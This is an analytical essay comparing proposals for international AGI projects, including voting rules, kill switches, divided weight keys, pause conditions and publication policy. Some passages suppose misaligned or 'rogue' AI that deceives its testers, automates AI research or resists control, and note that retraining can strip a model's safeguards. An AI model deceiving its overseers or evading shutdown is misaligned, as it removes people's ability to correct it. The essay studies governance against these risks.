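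*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) answers most of those questions with a table of design choices and a draft treaty in plain English. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries could buy in later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. The project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He calls this a much higher bar than some people use.

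The table and the treaty don't match, and several of the strongest safeguards appear only in the table.

### What counts as safe

The draft treaty aims to create AGI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and it defines each word. A safe model has been extensively tested to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and it cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as making new biological weapons. A secure model is one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically alter into an unsafe one.

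On loss of control, this definition requires only effort, so developers could test a model at length, remain unsure whether it was deceiving them, and still call it safe. This standard is too easy to meet, whereas MAGIC's "provably safe" may have been impossible. The misuse standard is higher because the model must be unable to help. The definition of "secure" is stricter still, and few capable models could meet it once their weights were public, because retraining can cheaply remove a model's restraints. The treaty nevertheless lets members vote to release weights.

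The treaty gives no one the job of certifying that a model meets these definitions. It provides for an expert committee, but only to decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived. A finding that it has would not stop any work, but would start a countdown to a new agreement, due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

### The limit on everyone else

Member countries could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the organisation's approval and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Non-members that respected the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

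The limit is about twice the size of the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, so it would be less disruptive than MAGIC's limit but would also miss more models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, fell well below it and would need no approval, however good they were at AI research. The organisation could lower the limit as algorithms improved. But the treaty does not list changing the limit among the decisions that need broad agreement, so the United States could probably set it alone.

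In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill considers the ability to fully automate AI research the most worrying one, because it might lead very quickly from models that are easy to control to a superintelligence that is not. Most plans for a joint project forbid all frontier training elsewhere, which also blocks helpful systems, such as AI for forecasting or for finding treaties that benefit both sides. He would restrict only large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Few developers can afford runs that large, so the project could audit each model at intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the company.

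A reader doubted that anyone could clearly separate AI that does AI research from other AI. The note compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which governments enforce without a complete definition of the crime. That comparison works for a company that deliberately breaks the rule, but it is less helpful for an honest company training a general coding model, since writing and testing code is a large part of AI research. Depending on how strictly inspectors applied the rule, they would have to refuse most general-purpose models above the limit or only a few.

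None of this binds the project itself. Its developers could automate AI research, and the treaty sets no separate condition for when they may do so.

### Contractors and a scaling policy

Like the original Intelsat, the organisation would hire companies to do the technical work. MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The organisation would own the resulting models. Neither the table nor the treaty creates a safety division, reserves money for alignment research or requires safety results to be published. Any such provisions would depend on the contract. The allies could bargain for good terms, because the choice of contractor needs a two-thirds vote. Replacing a contractor that neglected safety would presumably need one too.

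A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The contractor would not appoint the governors, so they could oversee its work independently. But they would also represent the project's shareholders, and the design gives them no scientific auditors of their own, whereas the Centre for Future Generations gave its member governments two boards of experts.

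The treaty's main rule for development, a single sentence, is that work will follow a responsible scaling policy, which members must approve by a two-thirds vote. This policy could contain a pause condition, but the treaty sets no minimum contents and does not require members to finish it before training starts. It also does not appoint anyone to judge whether the contractor is complying.

### Fifty-two per cent of the votes

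A country's votes would match its equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would get 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies would share the profits but have no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the vote, could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, so it would need another 14.7 points. The other eight founders, its closest partners, could supply just enough, bringing the total to 67 per cent. If the later investors and the countries in good standing voted with the United States instead, it would have 85 per cent and could overrule all eight.

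Those figures assume that countries buy all of the last 23 per cent. If companies bought it, that equity would carry no votes. MacAskill does not specify whether two-thirds would then mean two-thirds of all equity or of the remaining votes, and the answer could decide who controls the project.

| Situation | US share of the votes | What the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries own all the equity | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 points |
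| Companies own 23%, and the total stays at 100 | 52% | 14.7 of the 25 points other countries hold |
| Companies own 23%, and the organisation recounts votes among countries | 52/77, or 67.5% | No other votes |
| The same, and countries in good standing do not vote | 52/67, or 77.6% | No other votes |

The last row is possible because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, while countries in good standing need not be members. Without that complication, companies would have to own at least 22 of the 23 points for a recount to give the United States two-thirds of the vote. The United States could also start with two-thirds. If unsold equity carried no votes, it would have 67.5 per cent until other countries started buying, and members would probably be negotiating the scaling policy during that period.

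As a safeguard against this, the table also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would have to persuade five allies, and any four founders could block a decision whatever their equity. The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Adding it to the treaty would be easy, and without it the allies could lose their influence over safety if share ownership changed.

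Countries outside the founding group would have little influence under either version. If every country were in good standing, even India would receive less than 1 per cent of the equity from the reserved pool. The nine founders, all rich countries, would together hold 67 per cent and could outvote everyone else. One reader described the scheme as a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, mistakenly believing that those five countries alone held 67 per cent. MacAskill concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

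### Deployment needs two-thirds, but training does not

The draft treaty lists these as major decisions:

- which company develops the AI
- constraints on its constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a willing member, and whether a non-member is in good standing
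- amendments to the treaty, and enforcement of the organisation's agreements.

His constraints on the constitution would include one that stops the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This would give the allies a say in what the developers try to teach the model, but they still would not know whether the training had worked, which is the harder part of alignment.

The deployment rule favours caution. If enough members doubt a model, they can keep it in the laboratory without proving that it is dangerous. But the draft does not define deployment. A contractor could use thousands of copies of a model to design the next one without releasing any of them to the public. If this counts as internal research, the United States could approve by itself the use of AI that MacAskill fears most.

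The list of major decisions does not mention starting or pausing a training run. It may be incomplete, since major decisions "include" the items on it, but as it stands, both would be ordinary decisions. The United States could stop a run quickly without waiting for its allies, which might be valuable in an emergency. But if all the other members wanted to stop and the United States didn't, they would lose by 48 votes to 52.

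The scaling policy could correct this by requiring a stop after a particular finding. Enforcement might still be a problem because it is on the list of major decisions. If that entry covers the scaling policy, a contractor that broke the policy could carry on unless members gathered two-thirds of the votes to stop it. MacAskill may have meant only the enforcement of countries' obligations. The treaty should make clear whether the entry covers the scaling policy, because the policy would offer little protection if it were this hard to enforce.

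He has proposed something closer to a pause condition in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes a plan for the United States to pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed defined capability thresholds. During that month, countries would draft treaties on the problems that rapid progress would bring. The Intelsat treaty could have used the finding of its expert committee as a similar trigger.

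### Kill switches and divided keys

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. According to the table, leaders of all the founding members would also have access to "kill switches" in the data centres. The model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The treaty includes neither provision.

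MacAskill suggests dividing the weights with a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each founder knows one other point on the line. Any two founders could draw the line and find the secret, but one alone would learn nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six founders, the method replaces the line with a degree-five polynomial, which takes six points to determine. In practice the secret would probably be a short key for decrypting the weights, because the weights are enormous.

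This would give each founder an equal share of the key, regardless of its equity. Any four of the nine could keep a finished model locked, even if the United States had won the vote to deploy it. But the encryption protects a model only while it is in storage, because chips need unencrypted weights to run a model and training changes those weights at every step. Once the founders had unlocked a model in an American data centre, the United States could seize the building while the model was running. Preventing this would require the more secure chips that Brundage wants developed.

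MacAskill's proposal gives all the founders' leaders "access" to the kill switches, but it doesn't specify whether any one of them could shut down the data centres or several would have to act together. If one were enough, an outvoted ally could stop a dangerous training run immediately, which nothing else in the design allows. But a mistake by one government, such as New Zealand's, or a hacker who broke into the least secure of the nine, could also shut down the entire project. Requiring more leaders to act together would reduce that danger but make the switch slower to use. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, mentions a remote switch that works when a set number of keyholders sign, say three out of nine. MacAskill could adopt such a rule, but he would still have to choose the number and say what would justify using the switch.

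He doubts that the United States would accept the switches. As a milder alternative, he relays a suggestion from the researcher Lukas Finnveden that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. If the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them, the loss would set the United States back about five months, given the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports. The threat might discourage the United States from breaking the agreement, but it would not stop a training run small enough for the remaining chips.

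### A design aimed at a different danger

Both devices are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres after AGI arrives. As a side benefit, a kill switch would also work on a misaligned model if someone noticed the problem in time. Much of the design follows the same priority, and MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) explain why in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. They think the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to act as a world government, so its voting rules would matter far beyond AI. They add in a footnote that project designs differ less in their risk of misalignment than in their risk of becoming autocracies.

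The Intelsat for AGI proposal uses a simple model to illustrate the danger of autocracy. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian ambitions, and n countries would have to cooperate to seize the project, the probability is 0.2^n. With four countries it is 0.16 per cent. The model assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently, which is doubtful, because political movements spread between democracies. The result also depends heavily on the missing treaty clause. Six founders would have to cooperate under the rule in the table, but the United States could seize the project alone if a recount gave it two-thirds of the votes.

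The claim about misalignment is less convincing. MAGIC would stop building unless its researchers could prove a system safe, while the Intelsat treaty lets one government decide whether to continue training. This difference could matter a great deal if alignment proved hard. MacAskill and Hadshar may mean that voting rules and ownership have little effect on misalignment by themselves. If so, that would be a reason to add separate safety provisions.

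### Speeding up in order to slow down

The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, a trade he would "gladly" make if developers had more control, including the ability to stop and start. Like Brundage, he wants a lead large enough to allow a pause, perhaps of a few months at a critical point. Bigger budgets would also encourage companies to take part.

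If the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, a run three times larger than normal arrives about eight months early, and one ten times larger about 17 months early. If computing power were all that mattered, the project would gain a lead of that length, and the world would have that much less time to prepare. A later pause could at most restore that time. Running early and pausing later is therefore worthwhile only if the project does pause and a month of safety work near AGI achieves more than a month of it now.

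MacAskill has a good argument for the first part. Near AGI, AI systems could do research themselves, which would make far more labour available for safety. He thinks that without perfect alignment, people could still control these systems, or even pay them, while they were around human level. But they could also improve AI capabilities, and a project with a new model ten times the size of its last would be under pressure to use them that way. A jump of that size would also leave fewer intermediate models in which people could notice a fault while it was still manageable.

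The project may not need the extra lead. If the ban on outside training worked, there would be no close competitor. If the concern is China, the largest American sites are already well ahead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the whole gap between the countries, and rivals could still catch up by finding better algorithms or by stealing weights, which larger training runs would not prevent.

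The plan also has to start early. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a run ten times larger would then cost about $10 trillion. He suggests that governments promise to buy chips in advance, commission power plants and waive environmental rules. Members would therefore commit large sums to the acceleration at the outset, while the United States could choose later whether to slow down. Members could make the bargain more balanced by releasing the money for each larger run only after the previous model had met the conditions in the scaling policy.

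### Can nine governments keep a secret?

One reader of the 2025 report thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to keep a multinational project from spreading the technology, and that this alone might rule out such a project. The original Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, so an AGI version could not copy it without changes.

Forethought replied that some spread of the technology might be good, because it would prevent one country from monopolising it. To limit unwanted spread, the project could restrict its membership, require strong security from its contractors and share only some of its information. Member countries would also have less reason to build or publish their own frontier models. Dividing the model weights among the founders puts part of this reply into practice. It does less to protect training methods, which engineers remember and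 can take to their next employer. Spreading the data centres over several countries would also give thieves more sites to attack.

Bostrom prefers to avoid a new international body and proposes that AGI companies sell shares to investors around the world while the host government regulates them. He argues that international organisations are often slow, that a new one would be untested, and that keeping secrets would be difficult with staff from nearly 200 countries. MacAskill's group of nine reduces the secrecy problem. In both plans, the power to stop training would rest with the American government. The Intelsat plan also gives allies a formal role in deciding when to deploy a model and what values to give it.

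MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the proposal. He now puts more weight on the possibility that a burst of progress from software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, there would be less need to put AGI development under a single organisation. According to the summary of a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought explored the idea mainly as a safer alternative to a project run by the United States alone. It has no current plans to continue the work, so someone else would have to reconcile the treaty with the table.

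## Partnerships of mid-sized powers: Bengio's network of laboratories and the Oxford blueprint

MacAskill's treaty would let the United States decide alone whether training continues. Two other plans avoid relying on one leading country, and both involve Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

Bengio argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023) that the safest course was for international organisations, acting for no single company or country, to develop the most powerful systems. Governments would supervise these organisations, which would keep the code, the model weights and some of the engineering methods secret. A committee, rather than one person, would decide what to ask a new system during its first tests. Few other plans have a rule for this stage, when a dangerous model may already exist but nobody outside the laboratory has used it.

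The FAQ also has a rough formula for the risk, which multiplies three probabilities: that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI, that somebody then gives such a system a catastrophic goal or lets it become autonomous and misaligned, and that society's defences fail. With invented values of 50, 75 and 50 per cent, the risk is about 19 per cent. If better defences cut the last figure to 10 per cent, the risk falls to just under 4 per cent. Regulation acts mainly on the first two probabilities. Three months later, Bengio proposed an international network of laboratories to reduce the third.

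### AI that defends against AI

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, calls the network a "Plan B" in case regulation comes too late, or a country or criminal group ignores it. The laboratories would prepare defences against "rogue AI", meaning a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. His example is a cyberattack by millions of coordinated computer viruses, which no human team could devise or repel.

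Bengio reasons that people would need the help of superhuman AI to defend themselves against an opponent smarter than they are. The laboratories would therefore have to stay ahead of published research and build superhuman systems, although he accepts that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system is safe. The laboratories would need to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely use their own defences.

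In the FAQ, Bengio suggests a safer kind of system, an "oracle" that answers questions but has no goals and takes no actions. He admits that somebody could easily turn an oracle into an agent by writing a program around it, as the makers of Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT. Using an oracle for defense might also be slow, since people would have to carry out its advice during an attack.

### Why several laboratories

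Bengio wants a network partly for political reasons. If one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then became a dictatorship, everyone else would be in danger. If several democracies had laboratories, the remaining ones would have AI of similar power. Many governments would also need to deploy defences, because computer viruses cross borders. His scientific reason is that research groups make faster progress when they try different approaches and share the results.

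Bengio's main safety argument is that a network has no single point of failure. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, that AI would face several well-behaved systems at least as capable. If each of five laboratories had an independent 5 per cent chance of such an accident (an invented figure), the chance of at least one accident would be 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single laboratory, but the chance of all five failing would be about one in three million. The network therefore makes an accident more likely but improves the chance of surviving it. This is worthwhile only if the remaining systems can defeat the rogue one, and they may not be able to if attacking is easier than defending.

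The laboratories' chances of failure would not be fully independent. They have to share their advances to stay level with one another, and if they all adopt a training method with a hidden flaw, their systems may all fail in the same way. Sharing findings while keeping their designs different could reduce this danger, but the article doesn't require it. Sharing also takes time. In the FAQ, Bengio worries most about a sudden jump in intelligence from one new algorithm, and no other laboratory could match the one that found it until it shared the algorithm.

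### Who would oversee the network

The laboratories would be non-profit and independent of any government, although governments would provide most of their money. Bengio thinks investors would push for unsafe products, because an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. Governments would be tempted to use AI to achieve military or economic dominance, so he wants the laboratories' rules to forbid this. The member democracies would negotiate the funding jointly, which would make it harder for any one of them to attach conditions.

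An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards, and possibly pool their computing power. It would work with a global body that includes non-democratic countries, and Bengio suggests a link to the United Nations so that a few rich countries do not keep the power to themselves. The umbrella organisation could provide independent oversight if the laboratories' managers had no part in choosing its leaders, but the article doesn't specify who would choose them. The article also gives the organisation no stated power to halt a training run and sets no conditions for a pause.

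Bengio wants the defensive methods kept confidential because an attacker, human or artificial, could study published defences and find ways around them. The laboratories would release safe applications in fields such as medicine, and probably share some safety methods with every country, but they would hide any discovery that made AI more capable. A leak of such a discovery would raise the first probability in his formula by making superhuman AI cheaper to build. Each additional laboratory gives thieves another target, yet the article sets no security standard. The FAQ treats an air gap as only a partial precaution.

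### The Oxford blueprint

Bengio also co-wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a 29-author memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. It addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial research talent, data and computing power, but too little to sustain frontier development alone. The memo doesn't define AGI, but it describes human-level AI as plausible in the near future and proposes that the partnership work at the frontier.

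The Oxford blueprint's central argument is about sovereignty. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI risks losing access or having its data copied, while one that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that bridge powers can escape this choice only by building frontier models together.

The mid-sized powers would start far behind the United States. In October 2025, according to the memo, the other G7 countries had computing power equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the American total. The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. The proposal relies on Europe's planned computing centres and on new methods that need less computation, which China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral had shown to be possible. It also relies on talent,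 since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who moved to American companies long ago, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

The passages on safety are brief:

- Responsible AI development would be a strategic goal, and would help to recruit researchers who dislike the secrecy of the leading companies.
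- The partnership would not have to satisfy shareholders, so it could bet on neglected approaches, including ways to make advanced AI more trustworthy and ethical.
- Members could regularly share research findings, under an agreement that also covered trade secrets.
- Member governments would oversee the appointed managers but leave them free to act quickly.
- By competing for scarce researchers, the partnership might encourage other developers to behave more responsibly.

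Nearly all of these provisions are aims or options, so a laboratory could adopt every one of them and still train a model that its own scientists considered dangerous.

Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license models, run them centrally or publish them openly. The memo assumes licensing for illustration. The choice matters for safety because only a central operator could reliably withdraw a faulty model. In a footnote, the memo lists as a benefit that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold the technology completely. Those differences could also make it hard to withhold a model that was too dangerous to release.

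### What the blueprint leaves out

The memo does not provide for a safety division, a pause condition, or any money or computing power reserved for alignment research. Member governments would supervise the managers, much as CERN's Council does, but no independent body would review safety. The memo also places no limit on what developers outside the partnership may build, so American and Chinese companies would carry on as before.

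The Oxford blueprint also does not address the use of AI to develop more AI, which Miotti wants to ban and MacAskill considers the most worrying capability. Abecassis and colleagues expect that frontier systems may rapidly improve the rest of the technology, but treat this mainly as a reason to have such systems. They cite a paper by Clymer and colleagues on minimum safeguards for autonomous AI development, but only when discussing how far slower countries could fall behind.

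The 2025 memo differs most from Bengio's own network on military use. His 2023 article would forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance, while the memo lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits of membership. The two are compatible if the partnership only protects its members. But the ban was meant to prevent an arms race, and the memo offers no substitute to stop members from starting one.

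### A short memo or another competitor?

The omissions may reflect the memo's length and purpose. It has only about ten pages before its notes and is explicitly meant not to pre-empt the founders' choices. Governments that haven't agreed to build anything have little reason to negotiate the details of a shutdown rule. Several authors work on AI safety, at organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and France's Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, and may have expected the safety design to follow once governments were interested.

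That explanation is only partly convincing. Abecassis and colleagues discuss patents, licensing rights and ways to contribute computing power, and on governance they recommend quick decisions without long searches for consensus. They could have added a sentence asking the founders to agree on a stopping rule. The Centre for Future Generations, also writing for European governments, specified a 25 per cent minimum for foundational research and two boards of experts.

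The way the publishers presented the memo also suggests that competitiveness came first. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the summary by co-publisher Paris Peace Forum, lists three key findings, none of them about safety. They cover the concentration of computing power, the choice between dependence and weakness, and the feasibility of pooling resources. The summary also warns that time to act is running out, which is the kind of pressure that leads developers to cut corners.

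As written, the blueprint is a plan for catching up, with the hope of doing so responsibly. It would add a developer to the race without slowing the others, and critics doubt that a laboratory still catching up would do much for safety. The founders could improve the plan by adopting provisions from Bengio's earlier article, particularly the common safety standards and the limits on military and economic aims. These provisions would have to be in the founding agreement, since members that had joined for economic or military advantage would have little reason to accept such limits later.

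### What happened in 2026

The argument about dependence soon looked stronger. In June 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an American export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

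The means of escaping that dependence looked weaker. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Commission did not open the tender for them until 30 July 2026. It offered up to 10 billion euros of public money, against an earlier ambition of 20 billion. The partnership would also run on American chips, as the memo concedes, which would give Washington a way to stop it. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department warning other governments against "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters, which obtained the draft, could not establish whether officials would send it.

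Brookings supports sharing large training runs among middle powers, but sees a weaker case for building another general-purpose model, because Chinese models close to the frontier are available almost for free. It recommends concentrating on robotics and on critical systems such as hospitals and power grids. Narrower systems are easier to test, so this programme would be safer than the blueprint's in that respect, but it would give middle powers less experience of controlling the most capable systems.

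Governments and companies have mostly started separate projects. Japan is backing Noetra, a consortium building models for robots, and South Korea has a competition for national models. The Canadian company Cohere partnered with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April (Fortune, 2026). The German federal agency SPRIND is running a 24-month contest for new approaches to frontier AI (*Next Frontier AI*). The European Future AI Lab, due to open in 2027, is closer to the blueprint because it involves several countries, though all are European.

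LawZero, the non-profit laboratory Bengio leads in Montreal, is a small counterpart to the network he proposed in 2023. In February 2026, the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to fund LawZero, which then planned to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would together provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The money will help to set up a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Like the network, LawZero is a non-profit with money from more than one democracy. But it is a single organisation, so it doesn't provide the independent rivals Bengio wanted, and its grant is less than a third of the blueprint's estimate for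 the cost of one leading training run in 2026.

Bengio, Lucia Velasco and Maximilian Negele, who helped write the blueprint, have meanwhile turned to influencing AI that others build. They advise a fund of about $10 million for work on middle powers. Its call for proposals, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, predicts that the United States or China will almost certainly build the first systems able to automate AI research. It identifies roles for other countries in supplying chips, evaluating models and verifying agreements. Velasco also co-directs a new Oxford programme on AI diplomacy, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*.

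However, building a laboratory together and gaining influence are connected. Riehl (2026), in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, reported on a meeting in Ottawa where one policy adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser wanted a coalition that could make such a call effective. A joint frontier laboratory might give the coalition more weight in negotiations, but its members would then have their own project to lose in a pause.

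Bengio has since called for stricter conditions than any in the blueprint. He told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and again that it is safe to deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He also called for licences, compulsory reporting of security incidents and liability insurance. In October he joined 400 scientists in asking for an international regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). If bridge powers accepted the same conditions for their own laboratory, it would need outside approval before each frontier training run. They would still have to decide who appoints the experts and how much evidence is enough for training to begin.

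## Open publication and the secrecy of hazardous results

Independent experts can judge a frontier system only if they see the evidence about it, but some of that evidence could help others build or misuse a similar system. A consortium therefore needs a rule for what it publishes. CERN, whose name some proposals borrow, has a very open rule. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available.

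### Why CERN's rule suits physics better than AI

The sentence of the CERN Convention that requires results to be published also rules out work for military requirements. CERN Courier recounts that the founders agreed on it when the public was acutely aware of what nuclear technology had done in the war. The two rules support each other, because a laboratory that publishes everything would struggle to hide weapons research.

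CERN can almost never keep a result secret. The Convention's security exception only lets member states withhold their own information, and every member would have to accept an amendment in writing. CERN now goes further and requires all its scientific publications to be public immediately.

Particle physicists can publish openly because their papers are of little use to anyone who wants to do harm. A reader who learns the mass of the Higgs boson still has no particle accelerator, which is the expensive part. In AI the expensive part is training, and it produces a file of weights that anyone can copy for almost nothing. A paper on a better training method is nearly as useful as the weights to a developer who already has the chips.

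The military exclusion would also achieve less for an AGI consortium than for CERN. CERN's treaty limits it to fundamental research on particles, which is far removed from any weapon. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help an army attack them. If a civilian consortium published such a model, armies could use it even though nobody at the laboratory had worked for them. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) includes a statement by FONAS, a German association of scientists who study disarmament, against undermining the separation of civilian and military research. With general-purpose AI, that separation would depend on who uses the results, which a laboratory cannot control once it publishes its models.

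A consortium could copy the rest of CERN without its publication rule. *The European Commission is playing with words* lists six features that made CERN a success, including its treaty, stable public funding and single site, but not its duty to publish or its military exclusion. The treaty for ITER, the international fusion project in France, is more flexible than CERN's. Its *Article 10 Information and Intellectual Property* requires publication "after a reasonable period of time", so that inventors can first protect their rights. A similar delay could give software companies time to repair flaws that a consortium's new model had found. It would help less with a new training method, because there would be nothing to repair.

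### Open by design: LAION and CLAIRE

The most open proposal came from LAION, a German non-profit that produces open datasets and models, in March 2023. In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), LAION asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to fund a supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Elected institutions in those countries would oversee the facility, which would publish its models and let researchers examine the training data. The petition does not mention AGI, but according to heise online's *Open-source AI*, LAION wanted open replicas of models as powerful as GPT-4 as quickly as possible.

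The petition was partly a reply to calls for a slowdown. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, and colleagues argue that companies and states would keep advancing in secret while public researchers could no longer examine the results. Schuhmann told Sifted that legislating to slow AI down was a "lost battle". The petition collected 3,627 signatures, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as unsuccessful.

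LAION's petition proposed that the facility include safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where recognised experts would study high-risk developments and design countermeasures. The results would be open to other scientists and to society at large. Laboratory security can't contain a hazard that others can reproduce from published results, such as a virus made from a published recipe. The petition restricts where dangerous experiments take place but not what anyone may reveal about them, and it has no rule for withholding a model that the experts find dangerous. In a letter to the European Parliament, LAION also proposed testing the highest-risk systems in a secure sandbox.

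CLAIRE, the network of European AI laboratories, is open for similar reasons but proposes less on safety. Six hundred researchers launched its plan in June 2018. CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI* describes a network of research centres around a central hub with computing facilities on Google's scale, and a summary by CLAIRE adds a collection of datasets that researchers across Europe could use. CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023) calls for a public effort to make state-of-the-art AI research and technology broadly available, but has no rule for hazardous results.

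CLAIRE's proposal for open publication follows the example of the Human Genome Project. In the 1990s, the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome for profit, while governments funded a public effort so that universities and other firms would have the same knowledge. The project is a good precedent for breaking a commercial monopoly but a weaker guide to safety. Scientists need years of further work to use a genome sequence, whereas people can use a published AI model the day they download it.

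### What outsiders gain from openness

Suppose a laboratory reports that its model refuses to help with biological weapons. Outsiders who can only chat with the model can confirm the refusals, but those with the weights can also retrain it to find out whether the knowledge is still there. Schuhmann and colleagues similarly argue that access to training data lets researchers work out what a model has learned and how.

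Openness also helps alignment researchers elsewhere. A reliable way to detect deception would be useful to every laboratory, especially the one with the most capable model, which may not be the consortium. Chatham House suggests that interpretability research may not need the newest models, while people who design tests may need to copy a current model and could let it spread before anyone has tested it properly. A consortium could therefore reduce the risk by giving interpretability researchers its older models.

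The public can learn a good deal about an AI project without seeing its model weights. The Centre for Future Generations would make secrecy the exception in its proposed laboratory, and it suggests public safety assessments, whistleblower protection, and disclosure of models' capabilities and goals, including those of models still in training. It warns that public institutions often disclose the wrong things. Taxpayers can find out how a sub-project spent its money but not why anyone started the larger programme. For an AI laboratory, explaining why the governing board approved a much larger training run would build more trust than publishing every invoice.

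### Misuse and the loss of a lead

The main argument against publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute adds that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders who can use those models have a chance to repair their systems.

The time to prepare before open models catch up with closed ones may be short. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released in late January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, it was competitive with closed models about two months older, though it was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. A consortium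 that published its own frontier model would leave no time to prepare.

Criminals already use open models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed the wide availability of hacking software that attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

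This is good evidence that open models make attacks cheaper and faster. It is weaker evidence that secrecy would help, because the attackers were also getting into closed models. The NCSC found that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect for the time being, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. The case for withholding weights depends more on what later models will be able to do, especially whether they could help someone release a pathogen, since that harm could not be repaired the way a server can be after a break-in.

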